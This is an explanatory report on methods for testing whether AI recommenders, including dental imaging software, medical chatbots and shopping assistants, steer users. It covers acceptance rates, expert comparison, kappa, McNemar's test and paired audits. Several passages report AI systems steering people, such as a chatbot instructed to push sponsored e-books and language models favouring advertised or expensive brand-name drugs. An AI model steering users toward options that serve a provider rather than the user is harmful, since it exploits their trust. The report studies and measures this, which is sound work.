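# Testing whether patient-facing and consumer AI recommenders steer their users

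## What an acceptance rate shows and what it hides

Dental software can now analyse an X-ray while the patient is still in the chair. It highlights areas that look like decay and measures how far the bone around each tooth has receded. The dentist shows the patient the image, explains the highlighted areas and proposes a treatment, which the patient accepts or declines.

Many other AI systems now advise people on choices they can't easily check, including symptom chatbots, tools that suggest tests or drugs, and shopping assistants. A *recommender* here is any system that proposes an option to a person who then decides. Its *acceptance rate*, which dentists call "case acceptance", is the share of its recommendations that users follow. Makers often cite a high or rising rate as a sign that the advice is good. It may be, but the rate doesn't distinguish patients who agree after thinking the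 matter through from those who agree because the screen looked authoritative.

Overjet sells dental software of this kind. In *The Overjet Patient Survey*, Paganini (2025), the company's head of marketing, wrote that the average customer's case acceptance rises by 25%. He also quoted a dentist who had used the software with hundreds of patients and said, "Not one single patient has said no to my recommendations". The support for these marketing claims is slight. Overjet's sales page, *Give patients the full picture, from X-ray to estimate*, repeats the 25% with the footnote "Overjet customer data. Individual results may vary." In *How to Increase Dental Case Acceptance*, Paganini (2025) credits the figure to the patient survey, but that survey questioned 1,000 adults, who could not know how a practice's acceptance rate had changed. Elsewhere, Overjet (2026) gives a range of 15–25%. Overjet's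 *Case Study* of one dental group reports 34% acceptance without visualization tools and 72% with them, but the group combined the AI markings with other tools, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the AI.

It is also unclear whether 25% means a rise of 25 percentage points or a rise of a quarter over the earlier rate. Paganini puts the usual acceptance rate for routine treatment at around 70–80%. For a practice that started at 80%, a rise of a quarter would mean 100% acceptance.

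Evidence from outside the company is thin and less favourable. Slashcheva, Schroeder and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-produced radiographic enhancements in dental clinical care*, surveyed staff and patients at a non-profit dental group in Minnesota that had adopted Overjet's software. Of 25 patients who saw the markings on their own X-rays, 92% said they planned to follow the recommended treatment, though they answered in the treatment room, with their provider guiding them through the questions. Before using the software, 73.7% of dental assistants expected it to raise acceptance; afterwards, 26.3% said it had. The corresponding figures for dentists were 36.8% and 27.8%. The samples were small, but the results hardly suggest that every patient accepts treatment.

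If the 25% is real, it may be because patients understand more. In the controlled study *Patients' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry*, people spotted a lesion significantly more often when it was marked with a coloured overlay than with an arrow, although their trust in the dentist's diagnosis did not change significantly. That fits Overjet's account, in which the patient makes "an informed decision instead of a polite one". But seeing where a lesion is isn't enough to know whether it needs drilling.

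The rise could also come from the sales technique used with the software. Paganini supplies a five-step script for the dentist: show the X-ray, name the condition, state the consequence of waiting, quantify the problem, and offer ways to pay. No step covers monitoring the tooth or getting a second opinion. The dentists who buy the software may also be unusual. In a survey by the American Dental Association (ADA), 68.3% of dentists did not plan to use AI to explain clinical findings to patients, so those who do are a minority, and their acceptance rates might have been rising anyway.

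An acceptance rate also leaves out the number of recommendations. Overjet's *Improving Dental Care with AI*, an older advertorial, claims that dentists who use AI diagnose 28% more restorative procedures per exam. If a practice diagnosed 28% more procedures and its acceptance rate also rose by a quarter, its patients would undergo 60% more procedures per exam (1.28 × 1.25 = 1.6). Overjet says dentists diagnose more with AI because they otherwise miss a good deal of disease, which may well be true. The acceptance rate doesn't help us check this, because accepting an unneeded filling raises it as much as accepting a needed one.

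### Tilted advice and deferring users

Two separate things can go wrong between a recommendation and a decision: the advice may lean, and the user may fail to weigh it.

*Steering* is a systematic push toward some options for reasons other than the user's interest, whether or not anyone intended it. Money is the obvious cause, as when the health-records company Practice Fusion took payments from an opioid maker to shape the prompts that doctors saw. Legal caution can also cause steering. A symptom chatbot whose maker fears lawsuits may send people with mild colds to the emergency department. Training data can be another source. Moezzi and Hofmann (2026) note in *Selling Sickness or Helping Patients in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that dental AI may over-detect some patterns and under-represent others, depending on its data and its developers' assumptions.

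A recommender is *objective*, in the narrow sense that a tester can check, if its recommendation depends on the user's facts and preferences and does not change when only the provider's interest changes. Dental firms use the word more loosely. *Building Patient Trust With Transparent, AI-Backed Treatment Plans* (Aly, 2026) calls the findings of Overjet's software objective and stresses that it applies the same standard every time. Consistency is useful, but a consistent standard can still be wrong, like bathroom scales that always read two kilos heavy. Moezzi and Hofmann, who studied the marketing of four dental AI firms, object that coloured overlays give an impression of clinical certainty when they are an algorithm's interpretation. They do not deny that a convincing picture can help a reluctant patient who needs care, but they worry about advertising such as the claim by Pearl, a rival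 of Overjet, that its images make a treatment plan "harder for patients to question".

*Deference* means following a recommendation without weighing whether it is right in this case. To detect it, a tester needs an *independent judgement*, which is a decision on the same case by the user or an expert who has not seen the recommendation. Such judgements are rare in everyday practice, and sellers have little reason to want more of them. Aly says one benefit of showing patients the AI analysis is that they become less likely to have the work re-checked elsewhere.

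Advice can be tilted or untilted, and users can weigh it or defer to it, which makes four combinations. The desirable one is untilted advice that users weigh. *But it sounded confident* reports an experiment that comes fairly close to this. Participants saw chatbot advice on symptoms that varied in accuracy, tone and disclaimers, with no sponsor involved. They generally trusted the accurate advice and often, though not always, recognised the inaccurate advice as wrong.

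People can also defer to advice that isn't tilted towards a sale. *AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial with no sales motive, in which dental students who saw AI markings on X-rays agreed more with wrong markings in some difficult cases.

The cleanest example of users following tilted advice comes from shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 readers choose an e-book from a large catalogue, a fifth of which the researchers had secretly labelled as sponsored. When a chatbot had instructions to push the sponsored titles, 61.2% of readers picked one. Among readers who used a search engine that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% did, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. When the researchers did not disclose the persuasion, fewer than one reader in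 four noticed any bias. Because the researchers selected the sponsored books at random, the readers' own interests cannot explain the difference. It is less certain that readers deferred in the strict sense, since a person can weigh a sales pitch and like the book, though those who had not noticed the tilt could hardly discount it.

The technology journalist Joanna Stern did weigh the advice she got, which may have been tilted. Her dentist's office used Pearl's software, which marked plaque on her X-rays, and recommended a four-part gum treatment. She got three more opinions, all from dentists who thought a little home care would do, and concluded that practices use AI to upsell. Landymore repeated the charge in *Dentists Are Using AI to Scare Patients Into Unnecessary Dental Work*. Tanz (2026), Pearl's chief executive, replied in *AI in Dentistry* that the other dentists had accepted the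 finding of plaque and disagreed only about the treatment. His point is fair, but it defends only the marking. The recommendation came from the dental office, and it could be tilted even if the marking was accurate. However, dentists often disagree without any sales motive, so three extra opinions cannot separate upselling from ordinary disagreement. When Pearl asked 136 dentists to review 11 X-rays, they agreed on any given pathology less than half the time.

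### One acceptance rate, two kinds of user

Some made-up numbers show how much an acceptance rate can conceal. A recommender is right in 80% of cases, and users accept 85% of its advice. In one version the users discriminate: they accept 95% of the right advice and 45% of the wrong advice. In the other they accept 85% of both. Out of 100 recommendations:

| | Users who discriminate | Users who accept 85% of both |
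|---|---|---|
| Right advice, accepted | 76 | 68 |
| Right advice, rejected | 4 | 12 |
| Wrong advice, accepted | 9 | 17 |
| Wrong advice, rejected | 11 | 3 |
| **Acceptance rate** | **85%** | **85%** |
| **Good decisions** | **87%** | **71%** |

Users make good decisions when they accept right advice and reject wrong advice, which researchers call *appropriate reliance*. Following wrong advice is *over-reliance*, especially when the user's own first judgement was right. The discriminating users follow wrong advice 9 times in 100 and the others 17 times, though both groups have the same acceptance rate.

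The possible range is even wider. With the same 80% and 85%, users who accepted all the wrong advice would decide well in only 65% of cases, while users who accepted all the right advice would do so in 95%.

When a recommender is right in 80% of cases, users who accept all its advice decide well in 80% of cases, while users who reject advice more or less at random decide well in 71%. So when a recommender is mostly right and its users cannot tell good advice from bad, persuading them to accept more of it does them good. This is the best argument for treating a rise in acceptance as good news, but it depends entirely on how often the advice is right, which an acceptance rate doesn't measure. If a sponsor's influence reduced the share of right advice to 40%, users who accept everything would decide well in 40% of cases, and their acceptance rate would still be 100%.

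All these calculations count rejecting wrong advice as the right decision. That is correct for a yes-or-no question, such as whether to fill a tooth now, but it may not be when there are more options, since a shopper can turn down a bad laptop and buy a worse one. The calculations also treat every mistake as equally serious, although a patient who refuses a needed root canal may end up worse off than one who pays for a needless cleaning. Finally, they leave out the direction of the errors. Twenty wrong recommendations look like steering if they all call for too much treatment, but if they are split evenly between too much and too little, the recommender may just be fallible.

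Telling the two kinds of user apart requires separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports both and, where people's initial decisions were available, counts only the cases in which the initial decision differed from the AI's recommendation. Otherwise, a patient who had already decided to have the filling would raise the acceptance rate without having relied on the advice.

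### Why satisfaction and stated trust do not settle the matter

Asking users whether they liked or trusted the advice is easy, and vendors do it. In Overjet's patient survey, 72% of respondents said they would be more likely to accept treatment if a dentist presented AI findings, and 36% said they had felt pressured into treatment they did not need. The 72% were predicting their own behavior while looking at a sample image, with no diagnosis of their own to check.

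Users can be more satisfied with a recommender even while it steers them. Salvi and colleagues found that readers who used a chatbot rated the experience higher than readers who used the search engine, even when the chatbot was pushing sponsored books, though they were no more confident that the book suited them. Lay people also struggle to judge the quality of medical advice. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated AI answers of low accuracy about as valid, trustworthy and satisfactory as doctors' answers, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the low accuracy.

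A careful questionnaire, such as the one in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, can measure how much people trust the advice, but not whether the advice deserves that trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, points out that users may report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them, while others rely on a system they distrust because they have to. The review also criticizes simple agreement rates, which eight of the experiments reported, because they don't show whether the advice people agreed with was right. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), research on human advice has typically measured reliance as acceptance too.

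Stated trust does carry some information. In *But it sounded confident*, people trusted inaccurate advice significantly less than accurate advice. The researchers could see this only because they knew which advice was inaccurate, which a company surveying its own customers usually doesn't know.

Each question that an acceptance rate leaves open needs a test of its own:

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
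| Is the recommendation right for this case? | Comparison with independent experts |
| Does the recommendation change when only the provider's interest changes? | Paired audit: the same case twice, with a single difference, such as an advertisement |
| Does the advice improve or worsen users' own decisions? | Users' decisions before and after the advice |
| Do users catch wrong advice? | Planted errors |
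| Does the recommender move people's choices where no single answer is right? | Randomised promotion of different options |
| Are people better off afterwards? | Outcome tracking, against a randomly chosen holdout group that gets no recommendation or a neutral one |

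## Comparing recommendations with independent experts

To check whether a recommendation is right for a case, a tester needs an independent answer to compare it with. Researchers call the best available answer the *reference standard*. It occasionally comes from a better measurement, such as a more detailed scan, but usually from experts. The result of the comparison then depends heavily on who the experts are, what they saw and how often they agreed.

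### Running the comparison

The tester starts by drawing a sample of cases, including some in which the system recommended nothing. Suppose a chatbot suggests a blood test to 100 of 1,000 users, and experts find that 90 of those 100 needed it, as did 60 of the other 900. The chatbot missed 60 of the 150 users who needed the test, or 40%. A tester who looked only at its recommendations would find the 10 unneeded tests but none of the 60 missing ones. Checked this way, every system would seem to lean toward recommending too much. If recommendations are rare, the tester can draw half the sample from cases with a recommendation and half from cases without one, then weight the results to match the real proportions.

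Experts then judge every case without seeing what the system recommended. They should have the same information and options as the system, including "wait and see" if the system can suggest it. Seeing the recommendation first could sway them toward it, as wrong markings swayed the dental students in the trial Yesil summarised.

The experts shouldn't gain from either answer. A dentist who earns more by drilling is a poor judge of whether software recommends too much drilling, and so is an employee of the software's maker. But makers do run their own validations. *Statistical validation of a deep learning algorithm for dental anomaly detection* (Van Leemput, Keustermans and Mollemans, 2024) lists Envista–Medicim, the algorithm's maker, as the affiliation of all three authors. The work may be sound, but outsiders have more reason to ask how the company chose the cases and the experts.

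Experts will inevitably disagree on some cases, so the tester should decide beforehand whether to settle disagreements by majority vote, by discussion, or by asking another expert to adjudicate. Dentaltown's *JADA Pilot Study Tests Two FDA-Cleared AI Tools* (2026) describes a small study that tested two dental AI systems on the records of 90 patients at a veterans' health service in Los Angeles. Examiners first calibrated their judgements against one another, and adjudication settled the remaining differences. The systems were best at confirming that disease was absent. Whichever procedure testers choose, they should keep the original votes, because the final verdict doesn't show whether the panel was split or unanimous.

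The choice of standard can greatly change a tool's score. *User Beware*, a case series on drug doses for patients with impaired kidneys, compared the advice of six AI tools with the primary research literature and with Lexicomp, a drug reference. OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, agreed with the literature in 94.3% of cases and with Lexicomp in 72.3%. Claude agreed with the literature in 69.3% of cases and with Lexicomp in 27.7%, so it tied for second place by the first standard and came fifth by the second. Both standards are reputable, so neither score can be treated on its own as a tool's accuracy.

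The same tools also gave different answers when a user repeated a prompt. The recommended daily dose varied by 50% on average for OpenEvidence and by 469% for ChatGPT. Testers should therefore run each case several times, because the result of a single run may be due to chance.

### How far the experts agree

Percentage agreement overstates how well experts agree when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two dentists examine the same 100 teeth and each would fill ten of them. They agree on filling four and on leaving 84 alone, so they agree on 88% of the teeth. But they agree on only four of the 16 teeth that at least one of them would fill.

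Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected if each dentist filled the same number of teeth but picked them at random. In the example, pₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each dentist had wanted to fill half the teeth, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76.

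Kappa is worth reading alongside a study's other numbers because it is sensitive to how common a finding is. In *Impact of artificial intelligence assistance on diagnosing periapical radiolucencies*, Pul, Tichy and colleagues (2025) had two experts search for dark areas around the roots of teeth, which can be a sign of infection. The experts worked independently, using cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional X-ray scan, and settled their disagreements by looking again together. They initially agreed 90.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.74, which is good by the usual conventions. But the final standard had lesions in only 8.5% of teeth. If each expert had marked about that share, chance agreement would have been 84% and kappa about 0.37, so the researchers presumably calculated the reported kappa on some basis other than all the teeth.

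Disagreement among experts limits what a tester can conclude about the recommender. If two experts agree with each other on 88% of cases, and the recommender agrees with each of them on 88%, it is performing like a third expert, and the tester has no grounds for calling the other 12% mistakes. The useful comparison is between the recommender's kappa with the experts and the experts' kappa with each other. With a panel as divided as the dentists whom Pearl consulted, a good recommender would score poorly, and a bad recommender's low score could be attributed to disagreement within the panel.

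Evaluators can score the cases where all the experts agree separately. These cases give a cleaner measure of plain error, but they tend to be easy, and steering is more likely to show up in borderline cases, where a push in either direction still looks defensible. When the experts split, a recommender that matches the more interventionist expert nearly every time leans toward intervention, even if no single recommendation is clearly wrong.

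### Which way the errors lean

Suppose a tester compares two recommenders with an expert panel on 300 cases. Each recommender disagrees with the panel 60 times.

| | Recommender A | Recommender B |
|---|---|---|
| Both it and the experts would treat | 90 | 90 |
| Neither would treat | 150 | 150 |
| Only the recommender would treat | 45 | 30 |
| Only the experts would treat | 15 | 30 |
| **Agreement** | **80%** | **80%** |
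| **Kappa** | **0.59** | **0.58** |

Recommenders A and B agree with the experts equally often, and A has a slightly higher kappa. But B's errors cancel out across the 300 patients, so it recommends treatment for as many people as the experts do, while A recommends it for 30 more. Those extra treatments would bring in revenue for a clinic paid by the procedure and cost an insurer money.

McNemar's test checks whether such a lopsided split could easily be chance. It ignores the cases on which both sides agree. If the recommender has no lean, each disagreement is like a coin toss, equally likely to fall on either side. With *b* disagreements toward more treatment and *c* toward less, the test statistic is

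χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

For A the statistic is (45 − 15)² / 60 = 900 / 60 = 15, and for B it is zero. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in 20, and a value of 15 or more about one time in 10,000.

A more accurate recommender can make errors that are more one-sided. If a third system disagreed with the panel in only 20 of 300 cases, always toward more treatment, it would have 93% agreement, the highest of the three, and a chi-squared of 20. The test assumes that the cases are independent. If several teeth come from the same mouth, they aren't, and the tester has to use a method that allows for the grouping.

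A significant result shows that the recommender leans one way relative to this panel, but not why. The innocent explanation is that the recommender may have a lower threshold for ordering tests. Someone who thinks that missing a disease is four times as bad as ordering a needless test should order the test whenever the chance of disease exceeds 20%, since 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should wait until it exceeds 50%. If the recommender follows the first rule and the experts follow the second, the recommender will order the test and the experts won't for every patient whose risk is between 20% and 50%, even if nobody was paid to favor testing. The low threshold would still count as steering if the maker chose it for fear of lawsuits, but not if it reflects how much patients dread a missed cancer.

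Language models seem to lean toward more care, even without an obvious seller behind them. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports a study in the journal *NEJM AI* in which researchers gave 20 general-purpose models 200 notes from outpatient and emergency visits. They compared each model's care plan with the physician's and priced both at Medicare rates. The models' plans cost an average of $314 a visit, ranging from $209 to $599 depending on the model, while the physicians' plans averaged $97.

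Much of the excess came from visits at which the physician had ordered no tests. These visits made up 66.5% of the sample, and each model added tests to between 45% and 79% of them. A tester who sampled only patients with test orders would have missed most of this.

The researchers compared the pattern to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests to protect themselves from liability. Telling the models to be careful with money, or even extremely unwilling to spend it, lowered the cost but did not remove the excess. This suggests that the models have a threshold that a prompt can shift a little.

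But nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and included something the physician had left out, so part of the "excess" was care that patients should have had. The physician also had the advantage of seeing the patient. The researchers used other language models to extract the orders from both sets of plans, which may have added errors.

Models show a similar tendency when they recommend drugs. *Fine-grained Alignment of Large Language Models for General Medication Recommendation without Overprescription* (2025) compared models' recommendations with the drugs recorded in MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, and found that the models recommended notably more. LLaMA suggested nearly every candidate drug. Those models are now old, but *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) tested somewhat newer ones and found that most general-purpose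 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, prescribed more ingredients and higher total doses than physicians did for the same cases. HuatuoGPT-2, a model built for Chinese medicine, prescribed much less than the physicians. Adding an herb in a test case doesn't increase anyone's sales, so overprescribing is weak evidence of a commercial motive. To find out whether financial incentives affect the advice, a tester has to change those incentives and keep everything else the same.

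### Dental trials with opposite results

Patients usually receive dental software's output through a dentist, so researchers have also compared dentists' decisions with and without the software. Two randomised trials gave opposite results.

In 2021 Mertens and colleagues tested AI support on bitewings, X-rays that show the crowns of the back teeth and any decay between them. Pul and colleagues report that the dentists with AI support planned more invasive treatment.

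Pul and colleagues' trial used panoramic X-rays, which show the whole jaw in one image. Thirty dentists, half in Germany and half in Turkey, each examined 50 X-rays in blocks of five. For each block, they drew a sealed slip assigning them to work with or without the AI. They recorded whether each tooth had a lesion, how confident they were, and whether they would do nothing, investigate further or start invasive treatment such as a root canal. The cone-beam scans were the reference standard.

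| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy teeth marked as diseased | 746 | 345 |
| Diseased teeth missed | 785 | 851 |
| Share of lesions found | 46.0% | 45.8% |
| Share of healthy teeth correctly cleared | 95.7% | 98.0% |
| "Wait and see" | 20.7% | 23.0% |
| Invasive treatment | 29.0% | 26.8% |

False alarms fell by more than half, which benefits patients who would otherwise have had a needless scan or root canal. The effect on treatment is less certain. The paper's abstract says that AI support shifted decisions toward more conservative approaches, but the difference in the table was not statistically significant (p = 0.265), and the regression results fell on either side of the usual cut-off for significance. It is safer to conclude only that AI support did not make treatment more invasive.

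AI also changed the kinds of errors the dentists made. Without it, they had about as many false alarms as missed lesions. With it, they made fewer errors overall, but 71% of those errors were missed lesions. The seven most experienced dentists found 41.4% of lesions with AI, down from 50.8% without it, and their overall accuracy fell slightly. Software that helps reduce overtreatment may therefore be bad for a patient with an infection that an experienced dentist would have spotted unaided.

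The reference standard biases this count toward misses. Dentists find about 25–30% more of these lesions on cone-beam scans than on flat X-rays, so some of the "missed" lesions may have been impossible to see on the images the dentists had. The dentists would probably have had fewer misses if they had been compared with a panel reading the same flat X-rays. The change between the two columns is more informative than the balance within either, because the same standard applied to both.

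Both trials used dentalXrai Pro, so their results more likely differed because of the task than the software. Pul and colleagues note that AI for decay tends to help dentists find more of it, but in their own trial the number of teeth that dentists marked as diseased fell from 1,450 to 1,095. The more disease dentists find, the more they drill rather than wait. Decay also tends to progress, which gives dentists a reason to act on each new finding, whereas dentists who see a faint shadow at a root on a panoramic image may prefer to watch it.

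The software could therefore be equally accurate in both settings and still raise treatment in one and lower it in the other. Vendors who cite the root trial as proof that AI prevents overtreatment, and critics who cite the decay trial as proof that it causes overtreatment, are each generalising from one task. The root trial also used images from a single centre, taken from patients who had needed both kinds of scan. One of its authors co-founded the company that makes the software, though according to the paper he worked independently of it.

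A Dutch trial, registered as NCT07027189, should help with the decay question. Its protocol, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence During Caries Detection* (Cenci, Bronkhorst and colleagues, 2025), comes from Radboud University Medical Center. According to Veeva's copy of the registration, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Dentists' Decision-Making Process During Caries Detection*, each dentist will assess the same bitewing X-rays twice, with and without AI, at least a month apart so that they are less likely to remember the images. The AI will mark decay but suggest no treatment, so any change in the treatment plans will come from how dentists respond to the markings. In April 2026, Tundra Space's copy, under the same title, still listed the trial as not yet recruiting.

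### Brand-name drugs and the doctors' standard

A large study of drug choices by Sato and colleagues (*Nature Health*, October 2026) removed most of the medical difficulty from the comparison. Wanjek (2026) explains in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* that every scenario named both the disease and the active ingredient, so the models only had to pick a product containing that ingredient.

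AGI's *I modelli IA tendono a consigliare i farmaci più visibili sul web* (2026) describes a study in which researchers combined 123 pairs of disease and ingredient with 1,440 social and demographic profiles to create 177,120 scenarios. They presented these to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Llama 4 and MedGemma, asked for up to three FDA-approved products, and collected about 883,000 responses.

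Each pair had an average of 5.5 approved products, but a single product received 97.5% of the first-choice recommendations on average. These products were mostly brand-name drugs that were prominent in Google searches and had their own Wikipedia pages. Some were no longer on the market. 24tv.ua's *Будьте осторожны с советами чат-ботов* reports that the models agreed with doctors' actual prescriptions in only 29.7% of responses and chose the most expensive option in 74.5% of cases.

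Concentration alone is not a fault, since a recommender that always named the cheapest equivalent product would be just as concentrated and would benefit patients. But the models favoured more expensive brands. When the ingredient is already fixed, most patients seem to gain little from a more expensive brand, although a different formulation or device sometimes matters. Favouring those brands therefore fits the definition of steering. The models may have learned which names appear most often on the web, but naTemat's *AI faworyzuje popularne leki. Konsekwencje dla pacjentów mogą być poważne* points out that the study found an association with online visibility and did not show that visibility caused the choices.

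The researchers also simulated what would happen if purchases followed the models' choices, and annual costs rose by $55.6 million, or 1,019%. This estimate needs to be read with care. The baseline was only about $5.5 million, because the simulation covered just the ingredients with complete price data, and it left out many of the steps between a prescription and a purchase. When the researchers asked for generic or low-cost products, the models recommended more of them but still favoured a narrow set.

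Patients may see more brand names than clinicians do. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice, measured how often answers that mentioned a drug used its brand name. For the antidepressant sertraline, the brand name Zoloft appeared in 16.5% of such answers to clinicians and 35.3% of such answers to people asking about themselves. For aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, the shares were 13.4% and 36.7%. This analysis was exploratory and covered only three drugs. Most answers that used a brand name also gave the generic name, and the models may have added the brand because lay people are more likely to recognise it. Still, a tester who writes every prompt as a doctor could underestimate how often patients see brand names.

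The 29.7% agreement with doctors shouldn't be judged against 100%, because doctors don't all choose the same product. If they prescribed one product 60% of the time and two others 20% each, a recommender that reproduced those proportions exactly, but at random across patients, would match the individual prescription only 44% of the time (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04). With 5.5 products to choose from, blind guessing would match about a fifth of prescriptions. Compared with these figures, 29.7% is still low, but not as bad as it first looks.

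Doctors' prescriptions are also a doubtful standard. They are independent of the model's answers, but drug companies market to doctors too, and a prescription may reflect habit or what an insurer will cover. A model that knows only the disease, the ingredient and a short profile can't be expected to reproduce those influences. If doctors overprescribed a brand, a model with the same bias would score well.

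Price and current availability are better standards than doctors' prescriptions for judging recommendations between products with the same ingredient. Recommending a discontinued drug is wrong whatever doctors prescribe, and recommending a more expensive equivalent needs a reason. Price and availability can't settle choices between different treatments. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma*, compared models' advice with physicians' decisions for 13,614 Korean patients with liver cancer, and looked at survival as well as agreement. Survival is an imperfect standard because doctors choose treatments partly by how ill the patient already is, but it allows for the possibility that the doctor was wrong.

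### Judging the advice that clinicians reject

Expert review can also help explain a low acceptance rate. Hospital prescribing software warns clinicians about allergies, drug interactions and unusual doses, and clinicians can override the warnings. Reviewers read the patient's record to judge whether the clinician had a good reason for the override, for example that the patient had taken both drugs together safely for years.

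A low acceptance rate can make clinicians look careless even when the alerts are at fault. In a hypothetical hospital where clinicians override 90 of 100 alerts, the acceptance rate is 10% whether or not the overrides are justified. If reviewers find 80 of the 90 overrides justified, most of the alerts were noise, and the hospital should fix the software. If they find only 20 justified, the clinicians are ignoring warnings their patients need.

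The reviewers should also look at the ten accepted alerts, since a clinician who follows a mistaken warning may withhold a drug the patient needs. Ideally, they would judge each case from the information available at the time, without knowing what the clinician did or what happened to the patient. A reviewer who knows the patient came to no harm will find it easy to call the override sensible.

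## Changing only the commercial interest

A paired audit can show whether a commercial interest makes a recommender favor an option. It gives the recommender the same case twice and changes one thing, such as an advertisement, a sponsor, a commission or the order of the options. Suppose a man with high blood pressure asks a chatbot which of four drugs would suit him. If the chatbot usually picks one drug when given only his question and another when an advertisement comes first, his health can't explain the change, because his details were the same both times.

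### Running a paired audit

The tester writes a set of cases and fixes the user's details, the wording and the list of options in each. Every case then gets two versions, one with the commercial feature and one without. The tester runs both several times, in fresh conversations. The average difference between the versions is the shift:

shift = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ,with − pᵢ,without)

Here N is the number of cases, and pᵢ is the share of runs on case *i* in which the recommender chose the promoted option. If an advertisement raises that share from 40% to 60% in one case and leaves it at 30% in another, the shift is 10 percentage points.

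In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) define commercial influence in much the same way, as how much an intervention changes a product's chance of being selected compared with a baseline without it. Their definition covers paid advertising, a platform's preference for its own products, and text that outsiders plant where a model will read it.

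Testers may be tempted to add runs instead of cases, because a run is cheap and a good case takes an expert's time. But repeated runs of one case are not independent evidence. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of how language models choose between physicians, five models gave their most common answer in 82% to 99% of repeated runs. A thousand runs can establish very precisely what a model does with one patient and still reveal little about what it does with the next. The standard error of the shift has a part for each source of uncertainty:

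SE² = τ²/N + σ²/(N × R)

τ measures how much the true shift varies from case to case, σ measures the noise in a single pair of runs, and R is the number of pairs per case. More runs shrink only the second term. Take 30 cases, with τ at 30 points and σ at 50. Ten pairs per case give a standard error of 6.2 points, and a thousand pairs per case bring it down only to 5.5. If the tester instead writes 90 more cases and keeps to ten pairs each, it falls to 3.1.

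A tester can also vary several features at once, as long as each is randomized independently. The physician audit did this with the details on each doctor's card. Raising a doctor's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased the chance of selection by 31.4 percentage points, from a baseline of 20%, while raising the fee from $90 to $190 lowered it by 20.0 points. Having 400 reviews instead of 12 added 8.4 points. A clinic can campaign for reviews, so a recommender that favors doctors with more of them isn't necessarily favoring better doctors, though reviews may still tell patients something useful.

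### The drug advertisement experiment

In November 2026, Omar and colleagues published a large paired audit of drug advice in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Mount Sinai's *Drug Ads Can Influence AI Treatment Recommendations, Study Finds* (2026) reported the main result: models were more likely to recommend an advertised drug even when several treatments were appropriate. Shryock's *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (2026) reported that the researchers gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 physician-written cases, each presented either alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. The four experiments produced 258,559 responses.

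The main experiment used 13 cases involving prescription drugs. As HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) explains, the models had to recommend one of four named drugs. The advertisement described the product but did not ask the model to recommend it, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (2026). The models chose the advertised drug in 35.0% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. Portfolio, a Hungarian business site, gives the results for each model:

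| Model | Without ad | With ad | Shift in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.6% | 71.9% | +35.3 (23.7 to 46.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.4% | 64.5% | +32.1 (21.8 to 41.8) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 38.6% | 60.7% | +22.2 (11.8 to 33.2) |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 29.5% | 47.6% | +18.1 (6.5 to 31.1) |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.6% | 51.1% | +16.6 (6.8 to 27.5) |
| o4-mini | 36.2% | 45.5% | +9.3 (0.9 to 19.1) |
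| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.8% | 43.3% | +8.5 (1.2 to 17.7) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 43.8% | +7.6 (0.2 to 17.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.9% | 35.7% | +3.8 (−7.5 to 13.7) |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.2% | 37.2% | +3.1 (−2.0 to 8.3) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.2% | 35.6% | −0.6 (−14.1 to 12.9) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.4% | 34.5% | −3.6 (−17.0 to 8.6) |
| **All models** | **35.0%** | **47.6%** | **+12.7 (9.1 to 16.2)** |

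Eight of the 12 models show a clear shift, with an interval entirely above zero. In four of the 156 combinations of model and case, the model went from never choosing the advertised drug to choosing it every time. In two of those four, the drug was dapagliflozin for heart failure.

The table doesn't support a ranking of companies. All three Google models came from the lighter Flash line, while Anthropic's four included the much larger Opus, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the maker from that of model size. The researchers treat the differences as descriptive. The second-to-last row doesn't prove that Claude Opus 4.6 resists advertising, since its interval allows a shift of 8 points toward the advertised drug. With only 13 cases, the intervals are bound to be wide, however many times each case runs.

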